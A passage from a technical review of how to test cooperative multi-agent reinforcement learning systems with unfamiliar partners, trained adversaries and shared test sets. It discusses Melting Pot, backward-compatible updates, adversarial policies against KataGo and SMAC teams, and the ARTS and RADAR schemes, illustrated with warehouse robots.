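Melting Pot deliberately penalises such specialisation by drawing each focal agent independently from the submitted population. Suppose three robots succeed when exactly one enters the aisle, and in the training team one robot always enters while the other two never do. The training team's success rate is 1. If the test draws three robots independently from this team, the success rate falls to 4/9. With three copies of the same robot it is 0, because either all enter or none do. Robots that each enter with probability 1/3 would score 4/9 in all three tests. This penalty is arguably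 harsh on a fleet with fixed roles and a spare for each role. Leibo and colleagues reply that agents can still divide labour if they take up roles in response to what the others are doing.

Researchers can also use the suite's games without testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) takes four substrates from the suite, adds the individual rewards together, and evaluates agents only on the original games. Its agents are therefore tested with the same partners they trained with, even though the suite's designers wanted to test agents with new ones.

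A 2023 contest ranked submitted populations by their performance in Melting Pot scenarios. A normalised score above 1 meant that a submission had beaten the best baseline agent, and a score below 0 meant that it had done worse than the worst one. These scores do not show how much a submission cooperated, because scenarios differ in how much cooperation they demand. *Beyond the high score* (2025) therefore combines the contest scores with a description of each scenario's demands to build a profile of each submission's cooperative abilities. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the principle of testing in unseen scenarios to language-model agents.

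### Better components that make worse teams

An update deliberately replaces a familiar partner with an unfamiliar one. The developer normally checks that the new version is better than the old one, but *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows why this check is not enough. In its example, a doctor uses a program that predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions by continuing to trust the program on those patients.

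They tested this with a game in which paid participants judged whether objects were defective, with the help of an AI adviser. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Participants could also have the right answer computed, for no gain or loss. The adviser was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so accepting everything earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To earn money, people had to learn which objects the adviser got wrong. After 75 of the 150 objects, the adviser's accuracy rose to 85 per cent.

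People did better with the update than without it if the new version made only mistakes that the old one had also made, but they did worse if it made new ones, even though the adviser was more accurate. Someone who has learned the old pattern perfectly accepts advice on 80 objects in 100 and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the extreme case where the new version's 15 mistakes all fall among those 80, that person earns only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents per 100 objects, or 0.2 cents each, until they notice the change.

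Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Retraining made every program more accurate on the usual measure, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new version failed on 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right. Developers can reduce these new mistakes by adding a penalty for them to the training objective. A moderate penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, and a strong one lowered it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, because a new mistake matters most to those who relied on the old answer.

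The unchanged team member in these experiments is a person, who can relearn, whereas the unchanged robots in a warehouse often have frozen policies and cannot. But an adviser and a decision-maker don't have to pass each other in an aisle, so the results cannot show how large the effect would be among robots. To measure this, an operator could build the pairing matrix from software versions instead of training runs, with each version's score with itself on the diagonal and the scores of mixed fleets in the other entries. This would reveal which mixtures jam in the aisle before any customer's warehouse runs them.

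### Partners who agreed on a method and partners who did not

Researchers who favour testing with unfamiliar partners disagree about how unfamiliar those partners should be. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who cannot coordinate their agents' behaviour but can agree beforehand on a learning method. In this setting, which they call zero-shot coordination, an agent only has to work with others built for the same purpose. They prove that if one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer cannot do better than to use it too, provided that both know the game's symmetries and that the actions carry no labels that would let the agents single one out.

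Stone and colleagues make no such assumption about the partners. The pool can contain any agent that is competent in some team, including old programs whose designers never thought about teamwork. However, the tested agent usually has time to watch its partners and learn about them, whereas in pure zero-shot coordination its policy is fixed before they meet.

In the lever game, the score depends heavily on this choice. An other-play agent pulls the 0.9 lever, while a partner trained by ordinary self-play pulls one of the other nine, so they score 0. The first agent would have averaged 0.11 by choosing at random among those nine. If they play ten rounds and the partner never changes levers, an agent that copies the partner's last choice earns at least 9 points. But if both players copy each other after starting on different levers, they swap levers every round and never match. Stone and colleagues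 noted that the problem becomes considerably harder once the teammates know they are in a team.

An agreed method is a realistic assumption for updates within one company's fleet, because the same engineers train every version. Competing carmakers might agree on one through an industry standard, but the standard would not cover cars already on the road or human drivers. Broken or manipulated robots follow no agreed method, and they may not count as competent partners either.

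## The case for testing with adversaries trained against the system

An intruder who takes over a warehouse robot can choose how it behaves, and will look for whatever harms the other seven most. A test with one unfamiliar robot, however odd its behaviour, shows only how the team copes with that robot. Some researchers therefore hold that a system's resilience should be judged by how it performs against the most damaging behaviour possible. They don't know in advance what that behaviour is, so they search for it, usually by training an agent to do as much damage as it can.

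### The minimax value

If newcomers with policies σ replace the agents in C, the minimax value of the team is the lowest score that any choice of σ can produce:

V(π) = min over σ of J(π∖C, σ).

In the aisle game, where exactly one of three robots must enter, robot 1 always enters and the others wait. An intruder who captures robot 2 can make the team fail by sending it in too, so V(π) = 0.

The other two could have done better. If robot 1 tosses a fair coin to decide whether to enter and robot 3 keeps waiting, they succeed half the time whatever robot 2 does. No pair can guarantee more, because the team succeeds against an intruder that always enters only when both of the others stay out, and against one that always waits only when exactly one of them enters. These events exclude each other, so they can't both have a probability above ½.

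Game theorists usually reserve the name "minimax value" for this best available guarantee, the highest V(π) that any π can reach. We call it the value of the game to distinguish it from the value of a particular team. A team's exploitability is the difference between the two, which is ½ for the team with fixed roles and 0 for the coin-tossers.

### Training for the worst case

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can learn such a guarantee by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future return for each of the agent's own actions in each situation. Littman's method, Minimax-Q, keeps one for every combination of its own action a and the opponent's action o, written Q(s, a, o). It then values a situation s by the best mixture of actions against the worst reply:

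v(s) = max over p of min over o of Σ p(a) · Q(s, a, o),

where p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. After each step, with reward r and next situation s′, the method moves Q(s, a, o) a little towards r + γv(s′). For robot 1 in the aisle game, with robot 3 waiting, entering with probability p succeeds 1 − p of the time against an intruder who enters and p of the time against one who waits. The lower of the two is highest at p = ½, which is the coin toss.

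In a small two-player soccer game, Littman froze each trained player and trained a challenger against it. Players trained by ordinary Q-learning had beaten a random opponent almost every time, but they never beat their challengers. Players trained by Minimax-Q won more than a third of their games against their challengers.

Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation when there are many agents with continuous actions such as speed and steering. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) approximate it with M3DDPG, introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*. Each agent learns as if every other agent, including its teammates, were trying to lower its return. At each update, the algorithm shifts the others' actions one small step in the direction that lowers the agent's estimated return fastest, then trains the agent on the result. Because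 the step is small, the training prepares the agent much better for teammates that are somewhat worse than usual than for sabotage.

Assuming that every other agent is hostile can leave an agent with nothing to learn. If both of the other robots in the aisle game are hostile, they both enter and the third fails whatever it does. All its policies score 0, so it has no basis for choosing between them. An operator who fears that an intruder might capture two robots out of eight needs a less pessimistic assumption.

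### Freezing the system and training an attacker

An evaluator can run an adversarial test on any system, however it learned. The evaluator freezes all the policies, then gives a learning algorithm control of one chosen agent. The algorithm receives a reward of −r whenever the team receives r. When it stops improving, the evaluator runs the system with the trained adversary in place and compares the team's score with J(π).

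Freezing the other agents makes the search manageable because the adversary can treat them as a fixed part of its environment, which reduces its task to an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Freezing is also realistic, since operators of safety-critical systems often validate a policy and then stop it from learning.

The search need not find the most damaging behaviour. If it ends with an adversary σ̂, all that follows is

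V(π) ≤ J(π∖C, σ̂).

A large drop in performance against a trained adversary proves that the system has a weakness. The system may be sound if the drop is small, but it could also mean that the search for an adversary was poor.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on simulated humanoid robots that earlier researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The team kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the steps used to train the runner. The new blocker won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a blocker trained by self-play.

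It did so by dropping to the ground in a contorted position and never standing up, rather than by blocking, and the runner fell over without being touched. Odd behaviour alone doesn't explain the wins, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp each won less than 1 per cent of the time. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78 per cent of the time. But it beat the adversary in 99 per cent of runs, which shows that the adversary's earlier wins had depended on the runner seeing it.

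This is probably the best single argument for searching. Normal opponents would not have revealed the weakness, and neither would random ones.

Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. A runner retrained only against the adversary also lost its ability to play normal opponents. Training against both kinds of opponent largely prevented this, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

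They chose games in which one player's gain is the other's loss because, in a collaborative task such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A low score against an adversary therefore doesn't prove on its own that a team was badly trained.

### Capturing one member of a team

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) ran the test inside a team. They used QMIX to train five units in a SMAC battle against five enemies of the same types, then took control of one of the trained units. They ran 500 battles for each method of choosing that unit's actions.

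| Actions of the captured unit | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| the action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

A second experiment left the unit's policy in place and altered only its observations. Each observation consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the attack searched for changes to them that would make the unit take the action the adversary chose. The changes to an observation added up to 8.3 on average, and the reward again fell to about 9.4. Someone who can tamper with one unit's sensors can therefore do about as much harm here as someone who controls the unit directly.

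Random actions account for 8.9 of the 10.6 points lost in the fall from 20 to 9.4, so the fall is weaker evidence for trained adversaries than it looks. The adversary's tactics help explain why random actions do almost as much damage. It moves away from its team at the start, hides until the others are almost defeated, and then walks towards the enemy to be killed. For most of the battle, four units fight five. The experiment doesn't show whether any four units could have won, so it establishes that this team needed all five members, but is weaker evidence that the other four coordinated badly without the fifth.

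A trained adversary's advantage over a random one seems to grow with the complexity of the task. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker removes some of the actions available to a player in simplified poker and other games. The learned attacker was 2.2 times as effective as random removal in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective with 5,531 states. These are not team games, but a warehouse has far more states than either, which suggests that random faults would be a poor guide to the effects of deliberate ones.

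Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, widened the range of tests to cover tampering with observations, actions and rewards. They applied all three to QMIX and to MAPPO, another common training method, after both had reached a 100 per cent win rate in two SMAC battles. Both were fragile, and neither was consistently more robust than the other. MAPPO held up somewhat better in one test, while QMIX could still win some of the larger battles when the attack was on actions. The reward test corrupts training, so it does not represent a partial change to a finished team. Altering 10 per cent of the total reward taught the agents to flee the enemy together. Damaging or killing enemies brings sudden jumps in reward, which the attack was likely to turn into penalties.

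Lin's captured unit did most of its damage by withholding help, although it sometimes also lured teammates away. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), by Simin Li and colleagues, describes an attack whose main aim is luring. The name comes from social psychology, where a minority sometimes persuades a majority. The attacker controls one team member and has no access to the others' networks or observations. A second agent learns by trial and error which action by each of the others would hurt the team most in the long run, and the attacker learns to steer them towards those actions.

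Agents in a team influence each other, so an attacker rewarded for any connection between its actions and its teammates' could collect the reward by simply following them. Simin Li and colleagues therefore reward only the attacker's influence on its teammates. The attack worked in StarCraft II, in simulated robots whose joints are separate agents, and on a swarm of real robots. For a warehouse operator, this threat is more worrying than a robot that hides, because the six or seven healthy robots also contribute to the damage.

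The choice of the captured agent also affects the result. Lin and colleagues fixed it in advance. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) introduces an attack that picks the most important agent as the situation changes. The attacker has no access to the team's networks, so it first trains stand-ins that imitate the team and uses them to plan its attack. A test that fixes the captured agent in advance can badly underestimate what such an attacker could do, just as replacing only robot 2 made the team in the aisle game look more robust than it was.

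An attacker can also exploit the help that good teammates give each other. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that first disrupts one agent and then the agents that respond. In one illustrated SMAC battle, the attack hits the first agent at step 5 and its helpers at steps 6 to 8, and the team then loses every unit. In another, after disrupting the first agent, the attack disrupts a healer, a unit guarding that agent and two units firing at the enemies attacking it. The first agent gets no healing when it needs it and dies. A team whose members never helped each other would be less vulnerable to this attack, but it would be a worse team. The paper also describes training teams against such attacks, and the trained teams win in the illustrated battles.

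### Go as the long test

The longest contest between attackers and defenders has taken place in Go. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns by self-play. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and the size of this search is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it already plays far better than the best professionals.

Go is a two-player game, so attacks on KataGo can't show how a team copes when an attacker controls one of its members. They do remove the main doubt about Lin's StarCraft result, which is whether a better result was possible. The attacker in Go can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and ordinary amateurs can beat it, so KataGo clearly could have done better when it lost.

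In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

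A second attacker exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

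One member of the research group, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot, even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

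KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network. A test with that attacker alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developers' own, which they had expanded to include more positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker learned to beat the updated KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested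 that the convolutional design might cause the weakness.

| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | ring trap | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | ring trap with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
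| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring trap | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are hard to compare because the search budgets differ. The separately trained attacker, for example, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but levelled off at 4 per cent at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the ring trap's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. The defences made attacks harder and more resource-intensive, but each defended program still lost to a new attacker, often through a variation of the trap it had been trained against. Human players find these variations no harder to handle than the original.

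The network produced by the nine rounds could beat all nine attackers it had trained against, but it lost to new ones trained by Tseng and colleagues. For anyone testing a warehouse fleet, the main practical lesson of the Go studies is that retesting with an old adversary after a repair shows only whether the repair fixed the old problem, so checking for similar problems requires a new search.

KataGo has continued to improve, and its project released strong new networks in March and April 2026. The ratings on KataGo's website come from about two million games that the networks played only against one another. These ratings measure ordinary playing strength, and a highly rated network can still be vulnerable to attackers.

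Reports from 2026 suggest that Go programs are still much weaker against deliberately odd moves than against ordinary play. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one (Kang, 2026, *Ten Years After the AlphaGo Shock*), but he needed a head start of two stones, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026, *South Korea's Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo*). In August, the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately odd moves, even after giving the program nine stones (Ifeng, 2026, *Eight-Time Go Champion Ke Jie Shares a Sure Way to Beat AI*). No series of games backs up his remark, but it is consistent with the earlier experiments.

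### Unlikely attacks and imperfect searches

Preparing for a worst case that rarely happens can lower average performance. Suppose an intruder captures robot 2 at the aisle with probability q. The team with fixed roles succeeds unless this happens, so its average success rate is 1 − q. The coin-tossing team succeeds half the time either way. Fixed roles are therefore better on average unless q is above ½, which would be extraordinary for a warehouse. An operator who ranked the teams only by V(π) would choose the coin-tossing team and lose half the deliveries on normal days.

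This calculation treats q as fixed, which is reasonable for a worn bearing. But an intruder's decision to attack depends partly on what the attack would achieve, so an easy, reliable exploit makes attacks more likely. After the Go attack became public, other people used it to beat several leading programs. Gleave and colleagues also argue that trained adversaries are useful even when nobody is hostile, because they expose failures that ordinary testing misses. Their argument supports looking for the worst case, but not basing the ranking on it alone.

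The opposite worry is that the search misses the worst case. In the nine rounds of Go training, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather badly against the networks they were meant to beat, which made those networks look robust. The ninth attacker later beat every network in the series, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier attackers had got stuck. Attacks also improve. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new method of tampering with one unit's observations, using the same StarCraft map and training algorithm as Lin and colleagues. The method lowered the team's reward more than several older attacks did, including one designed for cooperative teams. A search is also limited to the kind of attack its designer allows, and Li and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of disturbance often failed to carry over to another.

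Defenders of adversarial testing can accept this and report the effort put into the attack along with the result. Tseng and colleagues, for example, measure robustness partly by how much computation an attacker needs. The finding that no adversary succeeded is weak on its own. If the report adds that the adversaries were trained from ten different starting points with a tenth of the computation used to train the team, an operator has some idea of how much computation a successful attack would take.

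Training adversaries takes little computation for small systems and a great deal for large ones. Gleave and colleagues needed about eight hours on four processor cores for each adversary, which is less than many SMAC training runs. The main Go attacker took more than 2,200 GPU-days. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Testing a team adds to the work. To test eight robots thoroughly, an evaluator would need eight adversaries for cases where one robot is captured and 28 pairs of adversaries for cases where two are, and would have to start again after every update.

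Some methods of finding weaknesses take less compute than training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for a varied collection of situations in which a policy does badly, without training an attacker. It can find a team's weaknesses, but it does not produce a robot that reacts to its teammates over a whole shift, as an intruder's robot would. An operator could reasonably run this kind of search on every update and save trained adversaries for major releases.

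Comparing systems is harder still. Suppose team A falls from 80 deliveries an hour to 40 against its own adversary, and team B falls from 80 to 60 against another. B may be more resilient, or its adversary may have learned less. Giving both searches the same computing budget helps only a little, since one can still get stuck. Tseng and colleagues ran all the attackers from their nine rounds against all the networks, and testers can do the same with teams. If A's adversary cuts B to 30, the ranking reverses. If neither adversary does much harm to the other team, the swap doesn't show which team is more resilient, because each adversary may have learned to exploit habits that only its own target has.

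## The case for one shared test set of cooperative and adversarial agents

An evaluator can avoid this problem by training the test agents in advance, independently of both teams, and putting the same ones into each team. Phan and colleagues propose doing this with a mixed collection of cooperative strangers and antagonists, and testing every system in the comparison with all of them.

### Older criteria for a good learner

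The idea that an agent should cope with several kinds of partners and opponents predates today's learning methods. In *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games*, Crandall and Goodrich (2005) set two requirements for an agent that plays the same game many times with others who may also be learning. The agent should never learn a strategy whose average payoff is lower than it could guarantee itself against anybody, and it should learn to cooperate or compromise when that benefits it.

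The prisoner's dilemma shows why the guarantee is not enough. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that always defects never averages less than 1, so it has the first property. But if its partner plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's last move, the agent gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3 per round. Crandall and Goodrich checked eight existing learning methods. Three, including Minimax-Q, had the guarantee, but none had both properties in every kind of game.

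Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, start from the observation that no agent can learn to play well against arbitrarily strange opponents. (They use "opponent" for any other player, including a cooperative one.) The designer therefore has to guess which opponents the agent will meet, and this guess is called the target class. For two players, they require the following, where ε is a small margin:

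- Against an opponent from the target class, the agent's average payoff comes within ε of the best that any strategy could get from that opponent.
- With a copy of itself, it reaches an outcome that no other outcome improves on for one player without costing the other.
- Against any opponent at all, it gets at least its security value minus ε. The security value is the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

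The last requirement protects the agent if the designer guessed wrong. All three apply only after an initial exploration period, because an agent can't respond well to a partner it knows nothing about.

When there are more than two players, Powers and colleagues divide them into those that use the method under study, those that belong to the target class, and those that may do anything, including collude. A warehouse where some robots have been replaced has much the same mix of unchanged robots, cooperative new ones and possibly a few adversarial ones.

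They also thought that formal guarantees were only a baseline and that any method needed practical tests. They ran their method and competing methods against the same list of opponents, which included other learning methods, random strategies and a player that always took the safest option. The games came from GAMUT, a generator covering 34 basic classes of game. This was already a shared test set, although the games were small tables of payoffs that every player knew in advance. Some three-player tests put two copies of a method against one outsider, and others put one copy against two outsiders. Their method did better when its copies were in the majority, which a test at only one ratio would have missed.

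### Training a team together with its saboteurs

In 2020, Phan and colleagues introduced the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS), which trains protagonists and antagonists at the same time. In a warehouse with N = 16 robots and an antagonist ratio R_ant of 1/4, 4 robots would be antagonists and 12 would be protagonists.

1. Set up two pools of 16 policies. Each robot has one policy in the protagonist pool, for normal work, and one in the antagonist pool, for when it is hostile.
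2. Pick four of the 16 robots at random and run them on their antagonist policies. The other twelve use their protagonist policies.
3. Run one episode and record it. The protagonists share the usual reward r, and the antagonists share −r.
4. Use the record to improve an estimate of the return. Adjust the twelve protagonist policies to raise the return and the four antagonist policies to lower it. Leave the policies that sat out the episode unchanged.
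5. Return to step 2 and draw again.

The random draw is needed because there are 1,820 possible placements. Any one robot works normally in 1,365 of them, so training it separately for each one would take 1,365 groups of antagonists for that robot alone. ARTS instead trains 32 policies and relies on the neural networks to generalise to placements that did not occur in training. In a run of 5,000 episodes, the length Phan and colleagues used for smaller systems, each placement would come up fewer than three times on average. But each robot would spend about 3,750 episodes as a protagonist and 1,250 as an antagonist, with the roles of the other robots changing constantly.

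The antagonists can recognise one another, but the protagonists' observations do not show which robots are hostile. This is meant to stop the protagonists from blindly trusting their teammates.

To use ARTS as a test, the evaluator leaves out step 4. The protagonist pool is the system under test. The antagonist pool comes from a different training run or, as Phan suggests, from experts who know the application. Because neither side learns during the test, the evaluator can repeat it on another system with the same antagonists. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the system works inside, and can make the test harder by raising R_ant.

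### One protagonist among antagonists

The highest ratio that still leaves an agent to test is (N − 1)/N, with a single protagonist. Phan and colleagues designed QMixMax, a special version of ARTS, for this case. It approximates Minimax-Q, which values a situation by the protagonist's best choice against the worst reply.

Finding the worst reply is the expensive part. In their simulated factory, every agent has six possible actions, so seven antagonists can combine their actions in 6⁷ = 279,936 ways. QMixMax trains the antagonists with QMIX, in which raising one agent's part never lowers the estimate for its team. The antagonists' best joint action therefore consists of each one's own best action, and the algorithm can find it by comparing 7 × 6 = 42 values. If o* is that joint action, the value of situation s is roughly

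v(s) ≈ max over a of Q(s, a, o*),

where a is the protagonist's action.

The shortcut has two drawbacks. The antagonists' preferred action, o*, is only as damaging as their training has made it, so it may not be the worst possible reply. The protagonist also looks for a single best action, whereas Minimax-Q looks for the best mixture of actions. The protagonist therefore could not learn the coin toss that protects two robots at the aisle against a hostile third, because that protection depends on being unpredictable.

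### Varying the number of antagonists

An operator who trains with ARTS has to choose R_ant beforehand, usually without knowing how many robots will fail. Phan and colleagues criticised their own scheme for this in 2021. A team that always trains with four antagonists may cope badly with one or with eight. If R_ant is too high, the task can become so hard that the protagonists learn nothing useful.

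Their replacement is RADAR (Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios). It draws a new R_ant uniformly at random from [0, 1) and keeps it for a phase of ten episodes, while the antagonists' places change every episode. RADAR updates only the protagonists after odd-numbered phases and only the antagonists after even-numbered ones, whereas ARTS updates both together.

The published algorithm rounds the number of antagonists up. With 16 robots, a draw of 0.3 gives 4.8, which rounds up to five antagonists and leaves eleven protagonists. Taken literally, this rule makes a small team of four robots equally likely to have one, two, three or four antagonists. The intact team, with no antagonists, would appear only if the draw were exactly zero, and a quarter of the phases would have no protagonists. Drawing the number of antagonists directly, from zero to three, would avoid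 both problems.

RADAR also has to divide the credit for a result among a changing number of agents. QMIX's combining network takes a fixed number of inputs, but VDN adds up one value per agent, so it can handle any number of agents. RADAR keeps a separate sum for each side, because one side's gain is the other's loss and a single sum over all agents would always be zero.

For the protagonists in an episode, the values Qᵢ,pro should satisfy

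Σ Qᵢ,pro = E[ (|D_pro| / N) · G_pro | s, a ],

and for the antagonists,

Σ Qⱼ,ant = −E[ (|D_pro| / N) · G_pro | s, a ].

G_pro is the protagonists' return, |D_pro| is the number of protagonists, and E[… | s, a] is the expected value given the situation s and all agents' actions a.

Phan and colleagues include the factor |D_pro|/N, the share of agents that are protagonists, because they expect episodes with few antagonists to carry too much weight otherwise. Whether it helps depends on whether the return is a total or an average over protagonists. Suppose there are 16 agents and each protagonist adds 3 to a total. Twelve protagonists earn 36, which the factor reduces to 27, and four earn 12, which it reduces to 3. The larger group's return goes from three times the smaller group's to nine times, so the factor makes the imbalance worse. If the return is instead an average of 3 per protagonist,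 the factor gives 2.25 for twelve protagonists and 0.75 for four. Both work out to 3/16 per protagonist, which is the desired balance.

### The test sets and the two measures

RADAR is a training method, but the test scheme in the same paper works for systems trained by any method. A test case consists of a group of trained test agents and the share of the system that they replace. Phan and colleagues sort the cases into sets:

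| Test set | Who joins the system | Share replaced | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | nobody | 0 | the training team itself |
| Cooperation | agents that learned the same task in another training run | 1/2 | 10 |
| Failure | antagonists from another training run | 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 | 10 for each share |

All the test agents were trained before the systems being compared. The cooperative agents come from RADAR with R_ant fixed at 0, which makes it ordinary team learning. The antagonists come from versions with R_ant fixed at 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, to match the share of agents they replace in the test.

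The ideal set gives the usual best-case evaluation. For any other case c, the evaluator repeatedly draws which positions to replace, runs an episode with each draw, and averages the results into a score g_c. The score counts only the agents under test and is divided by their number, so that different ratios can be compared. In the factory, each agent has a list of four tasks to complete at the right machines, and g_c is the share of tested agents that finish their list. In a second environment, where the agents hunt moving prey, g_c is the number of captures led by tested agents divided by the number of tested agents.

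Two measures summarise the results:

cooperation performance = average of g_c over the cooperation set

worst-case performance = lowest g_c over the cooperation and failure sets together.

The minimum covers both the cooperative and adversarial sets, so the lowest score can come from an unfamiliar cooperative agent. Phan and colleagues prefer the minimum to an average, in which very high scores in some cases could hide failures in others. They want to know the lowest performance an operator can expect after a change, though other summaries are possible.

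They acknowledge that neither measure is new, and cite earlier work by Crandall and Goodrich and by Powers and colleagues. They complain that research on deep multi-agent learning has "widely neglected" such measures in favour of the ideal case. Their evaluations correspond fairly closely to the older criteria. Cooperation performance corresponds to doing well against a target class, worst-case performance to the safety guarantee, and best-case evaluation to playing with copies of oneself.

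But the older safety requirement covers every possible opponent, while the new measure, worst-case performance, covers 40 test cases. Worst-case performance also has no built-in reference point like the security value, which Powers and colleagues compare with the agent's payoff. Phan and colleagues provide one for the four-agent factory by estimating the best possible result when antagonists block the entrance. This is harder in larger systems, where nobody knows the best possible result.

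### An example with four agents

The following figures are invented. Two companies each offer a system of four warehouse robots. Each robot has ten boxes to deliver per shift, and the score is the share of boxes delivered by the robots under test. The robots in system A have learned to pass each other on the right at full speed. Those in system B slow down and look first, so they deliver fewer boxes on a normal day. To keep the table short, the test set has two cooperation cases and one failure case for each ratio.

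| Robots replaced | Robots scored | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 38 of 40 (0.95) | 34 of 40 (0.85) |
| two, by strangers that pass on the right | 2 | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 12 of 20 (0.60) |
| two, by strangers that pass on the left | 2 | 6 of 20 (0.30) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| one, by an antagonist | 3 | 24 of 30 (0.80) | 21 of 30 (0.70) |
| two, by antagonists | 2 | 11 of 20 (0.55) | 12 of 20 (0.60) |
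| three, by antagonists | 1 | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 4 of 10 (0.40) |

A has the higher best-case score, 0.95 to B's 0.85. It also does better on cooperation, averaging 0.60 over the two cooperation cases to B's 0.55. But B has the higher worst-case score, 0.40 to A's 0.30.

A scores lowest with unfamiliar cooperative robots that pass on the left. In a test with only adversarial robots, both systems would have tied with a minimum of 0.40. The cooperation average includes the collision with left-passing robots, but A's excellent result with right-passing robots offsets it.

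The table also shows that dividing by the number of tested robots changes which of A's results is lowest. By number of boxes, A does worst with three antagonists, delivering four, compared with six with the left-passing strangers. But only one of A's robots was scored with the antagonists, and it delivered 40 per cent of its boxes, while the two scored with the left-passing strangers delivered 30 per cent of theirs.

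Even the worst-case score involves some averaging, because each entry is a mean over different placements. When three antagonists join A, any of its four robots could be the one left. If three of the four would deliver five boxes each in that position and the fourth only one, the mean would be four boxes, or 0.40, and the table would not show the placement that scores 0.10. An operator worried about losing particular robots should therefore ask for the result of each placement. Reporting every placement is easy with four robots, but four antagonists among 16 robots would require 1,820 results.

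### Comparing many systems with the same agents

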